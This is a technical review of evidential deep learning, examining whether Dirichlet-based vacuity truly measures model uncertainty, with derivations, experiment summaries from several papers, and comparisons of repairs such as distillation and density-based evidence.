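A network can have well-calibrated class probabilities and a meaningless Dirichlet strength, because calibration depends only on the Dirichlet's mean. The strength is a useful measure of knowledge only if low vacuity means that the network has learned a lot about similar inputs. Two tests of this are whether vacuity falls towards zero as the training set grows, and whether it still does so when the labels are noisy.

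Coin flips show how a score that passes the test behaves. Starting from the flat Dirichlet(1,1), Bayes' rule gives a strength of N + 2 after N flips. The vacuity is 0.17 after 10 flips, 0.02 after 100 and 0.0002 after 10,000, whether or not the coin is fair. But the standard deviation of the estimated probability depends on the coin. After 100 flips, it is about 0.05 for a fair coin and 0.02 for one that lands heads 5% of the time. So some measures of model uncertainty can reasonably respond to noise in a small sample, but that response should vanish with more data.

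A developer can run both tests on a real network. The data test is to train the network on a tenth, a third and all of the data and compare its average vacuity on the same held-out inputs. The noise test is to randomly replace some of one class's training labels and check whether vacuity rises on that class even with the full dataset.

### The best Dirichlet under the full penalty

*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) derives which Dirichlet a network would predict if training fully minimised an evidential loss. The result is simplest for the expected cross-entropy with the full penalty, which pulls the whole Dirichlet towards the uniform one. Suppose that, for a given input, label k has true probability ηₖ.

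1. The average expected cross-entropy is −Σₖ ηₖ E[ln pₖ], where E is the average over the predicted Dirichlet.
2. The uniform Dirichlet has a constant density, so the penalty is λ E[ln D(p | α)] plus a constant.
3. Together they equal λ E[ln D(p | α) − Σₖ (ηₖ/λ) ln pₖ] plus a constant. The sum in this expression is the logarithm of Πₖ pₖ^(ηₖ/λ), which is the density of a Dirichlet with parameters 1 + ηₖ/λ, apart from its constant.

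The total loss is therefore λ times the KL divergence of the predicted Dirichlet from that fixed Dirichlet, plus a constant. It is lowest when the two are identical:

αₖ = 1 + ηₖ/λ, S = K + 1/λ and u = K / (K + 1/λ)

The number of training examples appears nowhere in these formulas. For an input with label probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the best outputs are:

| Penalty weight | Best Dirichlet | Vacuity | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
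|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (71, 21, 11) | 0.029 | 0.810 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | (8, 3, 2) | 0.231 | 0.854 | 0.071 |
| 1 | (1.7, 1.2, 1.1) | 0.750 | 0.871 | 0.209 |

These values do not depend on the number of training examples. The number 1/λ takes the place of the sample size in Bayes' rule, so a network with λ = 0.01 reports the uncertainty that would be left after observing 100 labels for every input. It is overconfident about inputs with fewer than 100 labels in the training data and underconfident about inputs with more.

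The expected entropy, which measures data noise, also depends on λ, although data noise is a property of the data. It is close to the labels' true entropy of 0.802 at λ = 0.01 and less accurate at higher λ, so this error matters much less in practice than the error in model uncertainty.

Vacuity passes the noise test here. The formula for u does not contain ηₖ, so clean and noisy inputs have the same vacuity. But this also means that vacuity at the optimum is the same for every familiar input, so any differences between familiar inputs must come from training that has not reached the optimum.

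### Several methods with one objective

The result also applies to other methods, because Shen and colleagues show that the losses of the Posterior Network, its successor the Natural Posterior Network, and Belief Matching, a method based on variational inference, are all equivalent to the one above. The part of the later Prior Network loss that applies to familiar examples is equivalent too. For each example, all these methods minimise the divergence of the predicted Dirichlet from a uniform one with 1/λ added to the labelled class, although their original motivations were quite different. The important differences between them are whether they train on unfamiliar examples and how they compute the Dirichlet parameters.

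The original Prior Network measures the divergence in the opposite direction. When an input is ambiguous, the network's single Dirichlet must therefore cover a mixture of sharp Dirichlets in different corners, so it spreads out, which can reduce accuracy.

The squared loss of Sensoy and colleagues fits the same scheme if we treat the label as a Gaussian measurement of the probability vector. The target is then no longer a Dirichlet, and its normalising constant has no closed form, but the general formula gives a density proportional to exp(−Σₖ (pₖ − ηₖ)² / λ). This is a bell shape centred on the true probabilities ηₖ, and its width depends on λ, again not on the amount of data.

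### What happened in the experiments

The theorem assumes a network flexible enough to produce the best output everywhere and training that finds that output. To see how real networks behave, Shen and colleagues trained the later Prior Network, Belief Matching and both Posterior Networks on training sets of different sizes. Test accuracy rose with more data, but the average mutual information on held-out inputs hardly changed and did not approach zero. Expected entropy changed with λ, even though the data were the same.

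They then trained on CIFAR-10 with penalty weights λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 and measured how well model uncertainty separated the test images from four collections of unfamiliar images. Smaller weights generally gave a higher AUROC. With ten classes, the optimal vacuity for familiar images is 0.5 at λ = 0.1 and 0.001 at λ = 0.0001. Detection therefore generally worked best when the theory predicts almost no model uncertainty on familiar images, whatever the size of the training set. Choosing λ by AUROC sets the scale of the vacuity without accounting for how much the network knows.

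A third experiment replaced the evidential loss with the squared difference between ln αₖ and ln(1 + yₖ/λ), where yₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 otherwise. This loss has no expectation over a Dirichlet and no KL divergence. The networks detected unfamiliar images about as well as before, which suggests that the Bayesian-looking parts of the original loss were not responsible for their success.

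This equivalence depends on fairly clean labels, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. For a fair coin at λ = 0.01, the evidential loss favours (51, 51), with a vacuity of 0.02, but the replacement favours about (10, 10), with a vacuity of 0.10. On CIFAR-10, where most images clearly show one class, the difference has little effect. It could matter for medical images on which experts often disagree.

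### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Shen and colleagues conclude that these networks are better understood as energy-based detectors than as measures of uncertainty. In an ordinary classifier, the energy of an input is −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ), where zₖ is the logit for class k, so large logits mean low energy. An existing detection method trains a classifier to give familiar inputs low energy and unfamiliar training examples high energy, with a preset energy threshold for each group.

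If αₖ replaces exp(zₖ), the energy is −ln S. On familiar inputs, an evidential loss with the full penalty pushes S towards K + 1/λ, which is 110 for ten classes and λ = 0.01. A Prior Network also pushes S down to K, here 10, on its unfamiliar training examples. Both methods thus train the same quantity towards two values the user chooses.

Most evidential networks are trained only on familiar examples, so the loss sets S only for familiar inputs. For other inputs, S depends on how the network extrapolates. In a test on two-dimensional data, Belief Matching did not distinguish the region with training data from the empty region around it, while methods that modelled the density of the data or trained on unfamiliar examples did.

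It is less clear why plain evidential networks often do fairly well on photographs. Jürgens and colleagues suggest the networks' scores may estimate how densely the training data fill the feature space, but consider this a hypothesis that needs more research. Incomplete training may also contribute. If the network reaches the target strength first on common, clear images, vacuity will be higher on unusual ones. Meinert and colleagues found a similar effect of learning speed in evidential regression. A score that arises this way could be useful, but would depend on when training stopped.

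### What the wrong-class penalty does

Shen and colleagues write the 2018 method with a penalty on evidence for every class, but Sensoy and colleagues trained it with a penalty that excludes evidence for the labelled class. The formula from Shen and colleagues therefore does not apply to the original method. The short calculations below are not from their paper, and they give a worse result.

With clean labels, neither this penalty nor the usual losses limit evidence for the correct class, so a vacuity of 0 minimizes the loss even if the network was trained on only one example.

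Coin-flip labels with two classes are the case of the ambiguous scrawls, for which the penalty removed nearly all the evidence. For an output α = (a, a), the penalty before weighting is

ln a − 1 + 1/a,

which is zero at a = 1 and grows from there. The marginal-likelihood loss does not depend on a here, so for any positive λ the total is lowest with no evidence. The vacuity is 1 after unlimited data.

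The expected squared error does counteract the penalty, because its variance term falls as a grows. With the penalty included, the total loss is ½ + 1/(2(2a + 1)) + λ(ln a − 1 + 1/a). At λ = 1 this is lowest at a = 1.12, which gives a vacuity of 0.89. The vacuity falls to 0.36 at λ = 0.1 and 0.04 at λ = 0.01. A small λ therefore limits how much the penalty raises the vacuity under this loss, but the vacuity still depends on λ and not on the amount of data.

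Labels are rarely perfectly clean or completely random. The next table shows results for intermediate levels of label noise, again with two classes and unlimited data. The results are for the marginal-likelihood loss with a wrong-class penalty of weight 1, except in the last column, which gives the vacuity under the expected cross-entropy with a full penalty of the same weight.

| Share of the more common label | Predicted probability of that label | Vacuity, wrong-class penalty | Vacuity, full penalty |
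|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |

With the wrong-class penalty, vacuity measures data noise. It rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the labels get noisier, even though the network has all the data it needs in every row. This penalty also pulls the predicted probabilities towards one half. With the full penalty, vacuity is the same in every row, so it measures nothing about these inputs.

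### Evidence that reveals the class

This calculation is consistent with the close correlation between errors and uncertainty that Davies and colleagues found on MNIST. Most of their analysis used the same marginal-likelihood loss and wrong-class penalty, with the penalty's weight rising to 1.

They found that the strength S alone can reveal the class of a film review, and that this also holds, to varying degrees, on other datasets. A measure of knowledge should contain little information about the class, at least when the network has seen many examples of each class. They took S for each test input, trained simple classifiers on that number alone, and compared the best one with the full network.

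| Task | Classes | Accuracy from S alone (%) | Full network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 94 | 94 |
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 93 | 93 |
| Gender of a blog's author | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Topic of a newsgroup message | 20 | 76 | 80 |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 38 | 98 |

On the film reviews, S had collapsed to nearly one value for each class. This can happen if the network's error rate differs slightly between classes and the penalty turns that difference into different amounts of evidence. For a Prior Network on the same reviews, predicting the class from strength alone was only 55% accurate, close to guessing. That network had also trained on unfamiliar texts, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty, but a developer can easily test how well S predicts the class. If it predicts the class well, differences in vacuity between inputs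 probably reflect the classes more than missing knowledge.

### Can any loss reward honest uncertainty?

These results concern particular losses. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) had already set two requirements for any suitable loss. First, the expected uncertainty of the second-order distribution that minimises the loss should never rise as observations are added, and should fall at some point. Second, with unlimited data, that distribution should shrink to a single point at the true probabilities.

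The paper first considers losses that average an ordinary loss over the predicted distribution, without a penalty. If the ordinary loss is convex, replacing the distribution with its mean never increases the loss. Predicting a single point therefore minimizes the loss whether the model has seen ten observations or ten million, so the uncertainty doesn't fall as the data grows.

For the full penalty, they also claim that if λ is too large, the best distribution never shrinks to a point, because a little spread reduces the penalty more than it reduces accuracy. If λ is positive but too small, they argue, the best distribution is a single point from the start.

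Shen and colleagues found an error in the proofs of both claims. The proofs take the differential entropy of a single point to be 0, but it is minus infinity. A single point therefore has an infinite penalty for any positive λ and can never be the best prediction, so the claim about small weights is false. The claim about large weights, that the best distribution does not shrink to a point, holds for every positive λ by the formula above.

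The requirement that uncertainty should not rise with more data also fails, though not for the reason in the 2022 proof. For a fair coin with λ = 0.01, the observed frequencies after one flip are 1 and 0, so the best Dirichlet is (101, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.01. After many flips it is close to (51, 51), with a standard deviation of 0.05. The distribution becomes five times wider with more data because, after one flip, it was concentrated near the wrong probability.

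Bengs and colleagues also ran simulations, but these do not show what the text of the paper suggests. They computed the best distribution for simulated coin flips and measured its entropy on a grid of 1,000 bins, where a uniform distribution would have an entropy of 9.97 bits. For a fair coin they report:

| Penalty weight | 100 flips | 1,000 flips | 10,000 flips | 100,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
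| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 6.53 | 4.87 | 3.44 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 8.19 | 6.43 | 4.94 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.68 | 8.19 | 6.53 | 4.87 |

Uncertainty falls as the data grow at every penalty weight from 0.1 upwards, contrary to the paper's conclusion. Multiplying both the weight and the number of flips by ten leaves the entropy almost unchanged. This pattern would arise if the simulation applied the penalty once to the whole dataset, as Bayesian inference applies a prior. Evidential training applies the penalty to every example, so the total penalty grows in proportion to the data and the sample size cancels out. The table therefore seems to show uncertainty falling with more data in a way that it does not in evidential networks.

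Bengs and colleagues mention a possible remedy, which is to make λ smaller as the dataset grows. In the coin example, λ = 1/N would reproduce the Bayesian answer exactly. But as they note, the user would then be controlling the uncertainty from outside the model. It also wouldn't help with images, because a dataset may contain thousands of pictures like one input and only three like another, and the same λ would apply to both.

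### The scoring-rule argument

In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) try to show that no loss comparing a second-order distribution (a distribution over probabilities) with an observed label rewards honest reports of uncertainty. Proper scoring rules, such as the log loss, reward honest probabilities. A second-order loss would similarly have to be lowest in expectation when the reported distribution matches the forecaster's actual uncertainty.

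No loss can make the distribution a forecaster actually believes their only best report. Suppose one forecaster believes Dirichlet(1,1) about a coin and another believes Dirichlet(50,50). Both expect heads with probability one half. The loss depends only on the report and the label that occurs, so each report has the same expected loss for both forecasters. Any report that is best for one is therefore best for the other, even though the second forecaster knows much more about the coin's bias.

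The paper's theorem makes a stronger claim, that honest reporting cannot even tie for best, and it covers two kinds of loss. For one kind, continuous losses that fall exactly when the mean probability of the observed label rises, the claim appears too strong. With two classes, the squared error of the mean prediction meets these conditions, and its expected value is lowest whenever the mean is correct, so no forecast beats an honest one. The proof relies on an inequality that this loss cannot satisfy. Still, this loss does not depend on the strength, so it gives a network no reason to report the strength correctly.

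The other kind includes losses with a penalty that favours flat distributions. A forecaster can lower its expected loss under these by misreporting its belief. Suppose a forecaster has seen about 2,000 flips of a fair coin and believes Dirichlet(1000,1000). Under the expected cross-entropy with a full penalty of weight 0.1, reporting this belief gives a loss of 1.00 whichever side comes up, while reporting Dirichlet(6,6) gives 0.79. The paper shows that the evidential regression loss has the same kind of problem.

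Shen and colleagues reply that the scoring-rule result covers only losses that score the predicted distribution against sampled labels. If a sensible target distribution is already available, for instance from the predictions of many networks, a single network can learn it by minimising the KL divergence from it. This is correct, and it is the basis of distillation, but it does not help ordinary evidential training. Shen and colleagues' own unification shows that ordinary evidential losses depend only on the predicted distribution and the label, so the scoring-rule result applies to them. Bengs and colleagues had already traced the problem to the data, which contain only labels, while learning a distribution over probabilities would require observing probabilities.

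### Comparing with a reference distribution

If labels cannot provide a target, one can measure how much an ordinary network's prediction would change with a different training set. To define their reference distribution, Jürgens and colleagues draw many training sets of the same size from the same source, train an ordinary network on each, and collect the networks' predictions for an input. The spread of those predictions is the reference for that input. It narrows with more data and can be estimated when the source of the data is known. Jürgens and colleagues don't regard it as the one true measure of model uncertainty, since it depends on the architecture, the loss and the training algorithm. It also leaves out any error that all the networks share.

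Their theorems separate two ways of building the loss:

- If the loss applies to the mean prediction, as the marginal likelihood does, many Dirichlets fit the data equally well. Nothing selects the one that matches the reference.
- If the loss averages over the distribution and has no penalty, a single point at each input is among the best solutions for a sufficiently flexible network. It matches the reference only if all the retrained networks would agree.

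When the loss includes a penalty, the theorem establishes only that the learned distribution differs from the reference for some λ and some input, so a better λ might still solve the problem. The proof is more informative, because it shows that λ fixes the total model uncertainty over the training points and that nothing makes this total match the uncertainty the network should have.

They tested this on a problem with one input variable and two classes. The true probability of class 1 varied between 0.5 and 0.9, and the training inputs covered only half of the range used for evaluation. They trained 100 ordinary networks on fresh samples to estimate the reference, then trained evidential networks of the same size on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples.

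Without a penalty, the averaged loss gave extremely narrow intervals around the prediction. A full penalty with λ = 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, most where there were no training data. By Shen and colleagues' formula, the 95% interval around a probability of 0.5 should be about ±0.10 at all three sample sizes. The distance from the reference stayed fairly large for all six values of λ that Jürgens and colleagues tried, from 0 to 0.5.

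They also trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, with different starting weights. Under the averaged loss without a penalty, the Dirichlet parameters were still growing after 15,000 epochs. Under the marginal likelihood, the parameters varied widely from one network to the next. The penalty stabilised training by largely fixing both problems, but this stability came from a constant that the user had chosen, so the resulting uncertainty scores are not necessarily correct.

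### Larger models and the comparison with ensembles

In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) propose two requirements that need no reference, because they check only the direction of change. Model uncertainty should decrease as the training set grows, and it should increase as the model becomes more expressive, because a larger model can represent more functions that fit the same data.

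Under exact Bayesian inference, mutual information provably meets the data requirement on average. This is because its expected drop after observing a new label equals the information that label provides about the test input's label, which is never negative. A single surprising observation can still raise the uncertainty.

The requirement about model size has weaker support. It strictly applies only when the small model is a restricted version of the large one with a matching prior. For mutual information, it holds on average over all such restrictions, and Fellaji and colleagues accept that one can infer little from this average about any particular pair of models.

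One study measured model uncertainty as the average mutual information on test data for deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential networks. With every method and every amount of training data, larger models had less model uncertainty, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Uncertainty mostly fell with more data, with some clear exceptions. Techniques that discourage extreme predictions did not eliminate either problem.

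Ensembles, the usual standard of comparison, therefore fail part of this test as well. Fellaji and colleagues attribute the failure to poor approximations of the Bayesian posterior, not to mutual information itself. They designed a training penalty for ensembles, called the conflictual loss, that pushes uncertainty as high as possible when there are no data. They report that it restored both trends without reducing accuracy. Evidential networks have a more basic problem because, under the full penalty, the vacuity that minimises the loss doesn't depend on the size of the dataset or the model. Better optimisation would therefore bring the network's vacuity closer to a constant.

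### The defence as a useful heuristic

The main defence of evidential learning is that, even if most of this criticism is correct, many uses need only a good ranking of inputs by uncertainty, as with evidential regression. Jürgens and colleagues think this is probably why the method performs well in applications despite its theoretical problems.

In an example from web search, *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) treat the chance of a click as the probability that the user looks at a position on the page multiplied by the probability that the item there is attractive. Their model outputs a Beta distribution, the two-class Dirichlet, for each probability. They show that the likelihood they maximise is highest when every distribution shrinks to a single point, so the objection of Bengs and Jürgens applies to their model too. They still defend the outputs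 as a reasonable proxy for uncertainty, and suggest preventing the collapse with early stopping and an entropy term that rewards wide distributions.

On simulated clicks, for which the researchers knew the true probabilities, the best version of the model predicted new clicks better than an ordinary click model. Its distributions for the five page positions were centred near the true values. But there is no standard test for the width of such distributions, so the researchers judged it mainly by looking at plots, which makes the evidence for the model's uncertainty weaker than the evidence for its predictions.

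Defending vacuity as a heuristic is reasonable, but its usefulness has to be shown separately for each task. A ranking that separates house numbers from CIFAR-10 images may not find the inputs for which more labels would help. Hofman and colleagues reported poor active-learning results, which are hard to interpret but give no reason to assume that it will. A developer who wants to use vacuity to decide which data to collect should therefore compare it with random selection and with the entropy of an ordinary classifier.

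The defence also does not cover decisions that depend on the absolute value. Suppose a team plans to stop collecting labels once the average vacuity on held-out images falls below 0.05. With ten classes, the full penalty and fully successful training, the vacuity is 0.01 when the weight λ is 0.001, so the team would stop after its first batch. When λ is 0.01, the vacuity is 0.09 and the team would never stop.

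## Repairs and alternatives, and what they cost

When vacuity fails these tests, adjusting the loss rarely fixes the problem. The right-class term can restore accuracy and an information bottleneck can reduce overconfidence, but the network still learns its evidence from labels alone. Shen and colleagues trace the problem to using a single network, which cannot show how much other plausible networks would disagree with it.

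A repair therefore needs other information. The main candidates are examples of unfamiliar inputs, an estimate of where the training data lie, disagreement between several networks, and an explicit target for the evidence.

### Training on unfamiliar inputs

Prior Networks are also trained on unfamiliar examples, whose target is the uniform Dirichlet. The target for a familiar example is a Dirichlet with a parameter of 1 + ν for the labelled class and 1 for every other class, where ν is a large constant such as 100. The loss sums the KL divergences between the network's outputs and these targets, with a separate weight on the unfamiliar examples.

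The KL divergence depends on its direction. The original Prior Network uses the forward direction, which penalizes the output for missing any region that the targets cover, while the later version uses the reverse direction, which penalizes it for covering regions that they leave empty. For the ambiguous scrawl, with only two classes and ν = 100, the targets are (101, 1) and (1, 101). The best output in the reverse direction is (51, 51), a sharp Dirichlet between the two classes. The best output in the forward direction is about (0.21, 0.21), which puts most of its density in the two corners.

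The forward result has a mutual information of 0.46, compared with 0.19 for the uniform Dirichlet that the network learns to output on unfamiliar inputs, so by this measure an ambiguous digit looks less familiar than a Greek letter. Differential entropy does not have this problem, because it is highest for the uniform Dirichlet. This probably explains why the two measures disagreed sharply in Malinin and Gales's noisy-digit experiment. The forward version also needs an extra cross-entropy term to reach high accuracy, according to Shen and colleagues, while the reverse version does well without one.

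Training on unfamiliar examples does not guarantee better detection of unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues trained the reverse version on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 images as the unfamiliar examples. They tested it on house numbers, pictures of clothes, TinyImageNet (a collection of small, varied photographs) and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The average AUROC was 0.76 with mutual information, compared with 0.93 for the original evidential method, which had seen no unfamiliar images. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the unfamiliar training images came from TinyImageNet, but the AUROC on TinyImageNet was 0.62, the lowest of the four test sets.

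Published results for Prior Networks disagree, and Shen and colleagues attribute much of this to batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using their average and spread over the current batch of examples. Removing it from two standard image classifiers improved the Prior Network's detection of unfamiliar images, possibly because familiar and unfamiliar images affect each other's rescaling when they share a batch. Most large image classifiers use batch normalisation, so a developer may have to change the architecture as well as the loss.

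The method still needs only one network and one pass. Its main drawback is that the collection of unfamiliar examples has to resemble the inputs the system will receive later, and usually nobody knows what those will be. Training is also less stable. Shen and colleagues saw the loss fluctuate because the two parts of the objective conflicted, so they chose the final network by its validation accuracy.

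### Tying evidence to the density of the data

Nothing constrains an ordinary evidential network's output far from the training data. The Posterior Network replaces the freely learned evidence with an estimate of how much training data lies nearby. It first turns the input into a short list of features, z, and then computes

eₖ = Nₖ × p(z | k),

where Nₖ is the number of training examples of class k and p(z | k) is the density of that class's features at z. With 5,000 examples and a density of 0.01, the evidence is 50. At a density of 0.00001, it is 0.05. The densities come from normalising flows, networks that learn to reshape a simple distribution into the distribution of the data. The Natural Posterior Network uses one flow for all classes to set the total evidence, and a classifier divides that total between the classes.

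The formula includes the number of examples, so more data should mean more evidence, but both versions failed the data test when Shen and colleagues ran it. The network can probably cancel the effect of extra data by spreading its features out. The CIFAR-10 networks in that test had six features, and stretching each one by 47% divides the density by ten. The loss favours the same total evidence at any sample size, so training would tend to spread the features out as data is added.

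A bigger difficulty is that unfamiliar inputs may not land in the empty regions. Shen and colleagues trained a Posterior Network with only two features so they could plot them. The uncertainty was high away from the training data, as intended, but images from all four unfamiliar collections landed among the familiar ones. This failure, usually called feature collapse, is unsurprising, because a network can learn to tell trucks from ships without keeping the information that would separate both from house numbers, and a density estimate cannot recover information the features have lost.

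On CIFAR-10, the Posterior Network's AUROC with mutual information was 0.92, no better than the original evidential method's. The Natural Posterior Network reached only 0.20, so its ranking was almost reversed. Its accuracy was also several points lower than that of most other methods, which suggests a training problem, so the 0.20 is a poor basis for judging the whole approach. The extra computation is moderate. The Posterior Network needs a flow for each class, which means 100 flows for CIFAR-100. The Natural Posterior Network needs only one, but Shen and colleagues followed the official recipe of a warm-up for the flow and up to 100 epochs of fine-tuning.

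### Distilling many networks into one

Distillation trains one network to imitate several others. For an input x, suppose M trained classifiers give the probability vectors p⁽¹⁾ to p⁽ᴹ⁾. The single network then learns a Dirichlet under which those vectors are likely, by minimising

−(1/M) Σⱼ ln D(p⁽ʲ⁾ | α(x)).

The best Dirichlet is narrower when the classifiers agree more closely, so their vectors provide information about its strength that labels lack.

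Shen and colleagues compared three ways to produce the vectors:

- Ensemble distillation uses 100 networks with different random starting weights.
- Self-distribution distillation uses 100 dropout samples from one network.
- Bootstrap distillation, which they proposed, uses 100 networks that each train on a random 80% of the data.

The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four unfamiliar collections, with mutual information (MI) and differential entropy (DE) as scores.

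| Method | CIFAR-10, MI | CIFAR-10, DE | CIFAR-100, MI | CIFAR-100, DE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, reverse | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Belief Matching | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Posterior Network | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Original evidential method | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Fisher-weighted evidential method | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
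| Ensemble distillation | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Self-distribution distillation | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Training many networks helps little on CIFAR-10, because Belief Matching does almost as well with one. It helps much more on CIFAR-100, where the two methods that train many networks beat every other method by at least 0.10 AUROC with differential entropy. Distilling dropout samples did not help, so the benefit seems to depend on training separate networks. Corrupted CIFAR-100 images remained difficult, and bootstrap distillation had an AUROC on them of only 0.53 with mutual information and 0.68 with differential entropy.

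Shen and colleagues also report a clear advantage for distillation in selective classification, but their figures don't really support this. On CIFAR-100, the distilled networks were no better at detecting their own mistakes by entropy. The AUROC was 0.83 for both ensemble and bootstrap distillation, 0.85 for the original evidential method and 0.86 for the Fisher-weighted one. The distilled networks were more accurate, at about 65% compared with 63% and 56% for the two evidential methods, which is a good reason to prefer them.

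Bootstrap distillation did pass the data test, since its mutual information fell steadily as the training set grew, but it could still understate the uncertainty. For a simple average, the spread between random 80% subsets is only half the spread between entirely new datasets of the full size. The factor for networks is unknown because they also differ in their random starting weights.

The single network also learns to imitate the ensemble only on training inputs. The loss doesn't include the ensemble members' disagreement about a house number, so the network again has to extrapolate there. The comparison left out the undistilled ensemble, so it doesn't measure how much is lost in distillation.

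Distillation requires considerable training. Shen and colleagues trained 100 networks before the final one, and detection improved as they raised the number from 5 to 100, especially on CIFAR-100. The final network predicts in a single pass, while an ordinary five-network ensemble takes five passes but needs only five training runs. On CIFAR-100, one full run of 200 epochs on 40,000 images takes about as much computation as 24 million predictions, assuming that training on an image takes three times as much as predicting on it. Distilling 100 such networks would therefore use less computation overall than the five-network ensemble only after more than 500 million predictions. Distilling five networks would lower that figure to about 6 million.

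### Fitting a Dirichlet after training

A developer who can afford several passes does not need evidential training at all. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki train an ensemble of ordinary classifiers and fit a Dirichlet to their outputs for each input. The method uses the formula for the Dirichlet's variance in reverse. If the ensemble's probabilities for a class have mean m and variance v, then

S = m(1 − m)/v − 1.

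Suppose there are two classes and five networks give the first one probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. The mean is 0.7, the variance is 0.005, and the strength S is 41. If they give 0.4, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 instead, the mean is still 0.7, but S falls to 2.8. The strength now measures how closely the networks agree, and there is no penalty weight to choose.

With more classes, the method estimates S separately from each class and averages the results. This can go wrong when a class is very unlikely. If a third class has a mean probability of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.0001, its estimate of S is about 100,000. Averaging this with two estimates of 41 gives about 33,000, even though the networks' predictions for the two likelier classes clearly differ. The optional second step, which adjusts the parameters by maximum likelihood, might reduce this error. Giving more weight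 to the likelier classes in the average would be a simpler precaution.

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki report that their method matched or beat the evidential set-ups in selective classification. They also show why one ordinary network is a risky baseline. They trained 50 classifiers, identical except for their random starting weights, on a medical dataset. At an error rate of 10%, the share of inputs a classifier could accept ranged from 56.4% to 69.3%, so a developer who trains only one could get any result in that range. Avoiding this takes M training runs and M passes for each input.

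A version that takes less compute needs only one trained network. *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues, 2026) runs the network 100 times with dropout on, applies the same formula to the predicted class alone, and reports K/S. It tests this method on MNIST and on Titanic passenger records, with an unrelated forest-fire dataset as the unfamiliar input. The table gives the median uncertainty for the Titanic model.

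| Method | Test records | Noisy records | Forest fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidential method | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.003 |
| Information-aware Dirichlet network | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.012 |
| Dropout with a fitted Dirichlet | 0.026 | 0.028 | 2.0 |

Both evidential networks were most certain about the forest fires, which is a bad failure even for a small experiment. The dropout method was far less certain about them, but on noisy records its uncertainty hardly changed while its accuracy fell from 78% to 63%.

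The absolute values of the uncertainty, K/S, are also hard to interpret. On MNIST, the median was 0.33 for ordinary test images, 99% of which the network classified correctly, and 19 for pictures of clothes. On the Titanic dataset, the median was only 0.026, although accuracy was lower, at 78%. K/S can exceed 1 here because S can fall below K, so it is not a vacuity. It may rank inputs well within one task, but a threshold from one task would be useless for another.

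### Supervising the evidence directly

If labels cannot determine the strength, one can give the network a target for it. *Supervised Evidential Learning in Next-Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) does this for small language models that predict the next character of *Moby-Dick* or *Emma* from the previous eight. This setting is small enough to count exactly how often each eight-character string occurs in the training text.

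The model has separate outputs for the probabilities and the strength. The target for the strength is

S* = S₀ + n(x),

where n(x) is the number of times string x occurs in the training text and S₀ is a small constant, 5.4 for *Moby-Dick*. A string that occurs twice has a target of 7.4, and one that occurs 200 times has a target of 205.4. The training loss is the ordinary cross-entropy plus 0.3 × (ln S − ln S*)². This added little error. On *Moby-Dick*, accuracy was 46.7%, compared with 47.3% for the plain model and 45.1% for a conventional evidential one.

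Wang withheld the counts for a fifth of the strings to test whether the strength would still reflect them. After adjusting for how confident the predictions were, the rank correlation between strength and count for the supervised model was 0.17 on *Moby-Dick* and 0.21 on *Emma*, compared with −0.01 for the conventional evidential model on *Moby-Dick*. Wang also paired strings that had nearly equal predicted probabilities but very different counts, with one occurring at most twice and the other at least 20 times. The supervised model gave the more frequent string the higher strength in about 81% of pairs.

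The learned strength succeeded most clearly at recognising strings that never occur in the training text. Its AUROC was 0.76 on both novels, while the entropy of the prediction did no better than guessing. The strength output has only 65 parameters of its own. But looking the string up in the training text would give an AUROC of 1, so the learned strength is useful for this only where keeping or searching the text is impractical.

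Two further experiments tested what the network had learned. In the first, Wang added eight more copies of 150 passages to the training text and retrained the model. For strings that had occurred once, the target for ln S rose by 0.82 relative to unaffected strings, but the network's output rose by only 0.016, even when the model was trained on the new counts. The second experiment used random strings instead of natural text. The network learned the strengths for strings with known counts but could not extend this to other strings or recognise unseen ones. Its strength on natural text therefore seems to measure how common strings of that kind are, not how often a particular string occurred.

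This kind of evidence did not help find mistakes. Wang measured the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over every acceptance rate. On *Moby-Dick*, declining the predictions with the highest entropy gave 0.306. Declining those with the lowest strength gave 0.534, about what declining at random would give, since the overall error rate was 0.533. Rare strings are often easy to continue, while common ones are often ambiguous, and 56% of the errors came on strings that occur in the training text.

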